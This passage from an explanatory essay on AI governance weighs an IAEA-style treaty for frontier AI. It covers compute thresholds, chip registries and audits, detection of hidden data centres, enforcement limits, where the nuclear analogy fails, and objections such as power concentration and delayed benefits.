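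How easily anyone could spot an undeclared site depends on the size of the training run. The estimates below assume that an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Time 2,000 hidden chips would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 2 weeks |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 5 months |
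| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 4 years |

A site that draws 40 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use, is hard to hide, but one that draws 0.4 megawatts could fit in an ordinary office building. A low limit on training therefore covers more of the dangerous training but is much harder to police. Newer chips make hiding easier because a developer needs fewer of them.

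Chip records would help with small sites. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry and tracking who holds it, with random audits. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 2,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 150 chosen at random, the chance that all 150 are in place is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the sample covers only registered chips, so it would miss any that a factory never declared or that a company bought before the registry existed.

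Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Data centres could send auditors regular, anonymous reports on how the chips are used. Belfield describes a proposal to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a puzzle that an idle chip could answer in time but a busy one could not. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing. This protects trade secrets, but the auditor could not tell whether a busy chip was training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would then have to visit the data centre, check the chips for tampering and compare what they found with the reports.

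An AI treaty would need, from the start, to let inspectors visit suspicious buildings at short notice and to protect employees who report a secret project. Visits to declared sites would not be enough. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while IAEA inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The agency later gained wider access, but only in countries that agreed to it.

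Responding to a violation is the weakest step. Within a country, the regulator could halt the run and penalise the company and the data centre. Between countries, the agency could publish its finding and suppliers could stop selling chips, but a chip cutoff might take months to hurt a country that had already bought what it needed. The IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993, and the country still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA can refer such cases to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto action there. The main deterrent against either of them breaking an AI treaty would be that the other would resume its own programme.

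### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Llerena notes that nuclear experts have warned against copying the IAEA. The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is fairly good for chips and buildings. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel rods, and a large data centre is about as conspicuous as an enrichment plant. But a trained model is a file, and someone could copy its weights onto a few hard drives and carry them across a border. No instrument would detect them the way a radiation monitor can detect plutonium.

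Governments have owned the world's nuclear weapons, so they can negotiate a treaty and order their own armies to comply. The leading AI models are built by private companies, some of which publish their weights. An AI treaty would therefore need a national law in every member country to bind the companies, and each law would be difficult to draft and enforce. But regulators would have few companies to watch, because only a few can afford a frontier training run. Belfield thought in 2024 that international governance could focus on five to ten. He acknowledged that this approach depends on progress continuing to need huge amounts of computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would make it much less useful.

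The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest when inspectors have to tell civilian uses from dangerous ones. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons generally use about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. But the same AI chips can train a medical model or a hacking model, and one general-purpose model can do both jobs. Inspectors can verify the amount of computation, but the tests for whether a model is dangerous are less dependable.

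The nuclear example therefore supports a treaty that limits the size of training runs more than one that permits "peaceful" AI and forbids the rest. It also suggests that even an imperfect treaty can help. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, though treaties are not the only reason.

### The case against a treaty

Opponents fear that some countries would break the rules while others followed them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. That convention had no inspectors, so its failure is a stronger argument for verification than against treaties. Inspectors don't have to catch every violation, as long as they find dangerous projects before they finish. If a project used 2,000 hidden chips, inspectors would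 have about four years to find a training run of 10^26 operations, but only two weeks to find one of 10^24. The short time available to find smaller runs is a serious problem for MIRI's draft, which tries to stop them from becoming more dangerous by banning some research. But that research could be done by a few people, which would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

A country also gains less by cheating if it believes the danger is real. Llerena argues that if an uncontrollable AI threatened everyone, it would not matter which state built it, so every state would have an interest in preventing it. That is true, but governments may disagree about how likely such a disaster is. A government that puts the chance at 1% and expects to dominate the world otherwise may take the risk.

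The concern about concentration of power is harder to answer, because whoever controlled the chip registry could decide which countries had advanced AI. The nuclear treaty of 1968 recognised five countries as nuclear powers and asked all others not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promised to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later they still have thousands of warheads. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training together. He thinks this would be more legitimate than leaving it to large companies or a single state, though countries outside the alliance might not see much difference.

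Supporters can reply that power is already concentrated. Guterres said that a few companies and individuals were gaining power at the expense of governments, and that two countries and a limited number of companies had most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. A treaty could at least give other countries votes on the agency's board, a right to see the agency's findings and a share of computing power. Without these, they would have little reason to join, and the agency would mostly enforce an agreement between the United States and China.

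A halt would also delay benefits, perhaps including treatments for people who are ill now. This is a strong objection to MIRI's draft but a weak one to Belfield's agency, which would let development continue under supervision. Countries could reduce the delay by exempting specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But a system that helps design medicines may also help design weapons, so the agency would have to test even exempt systems.
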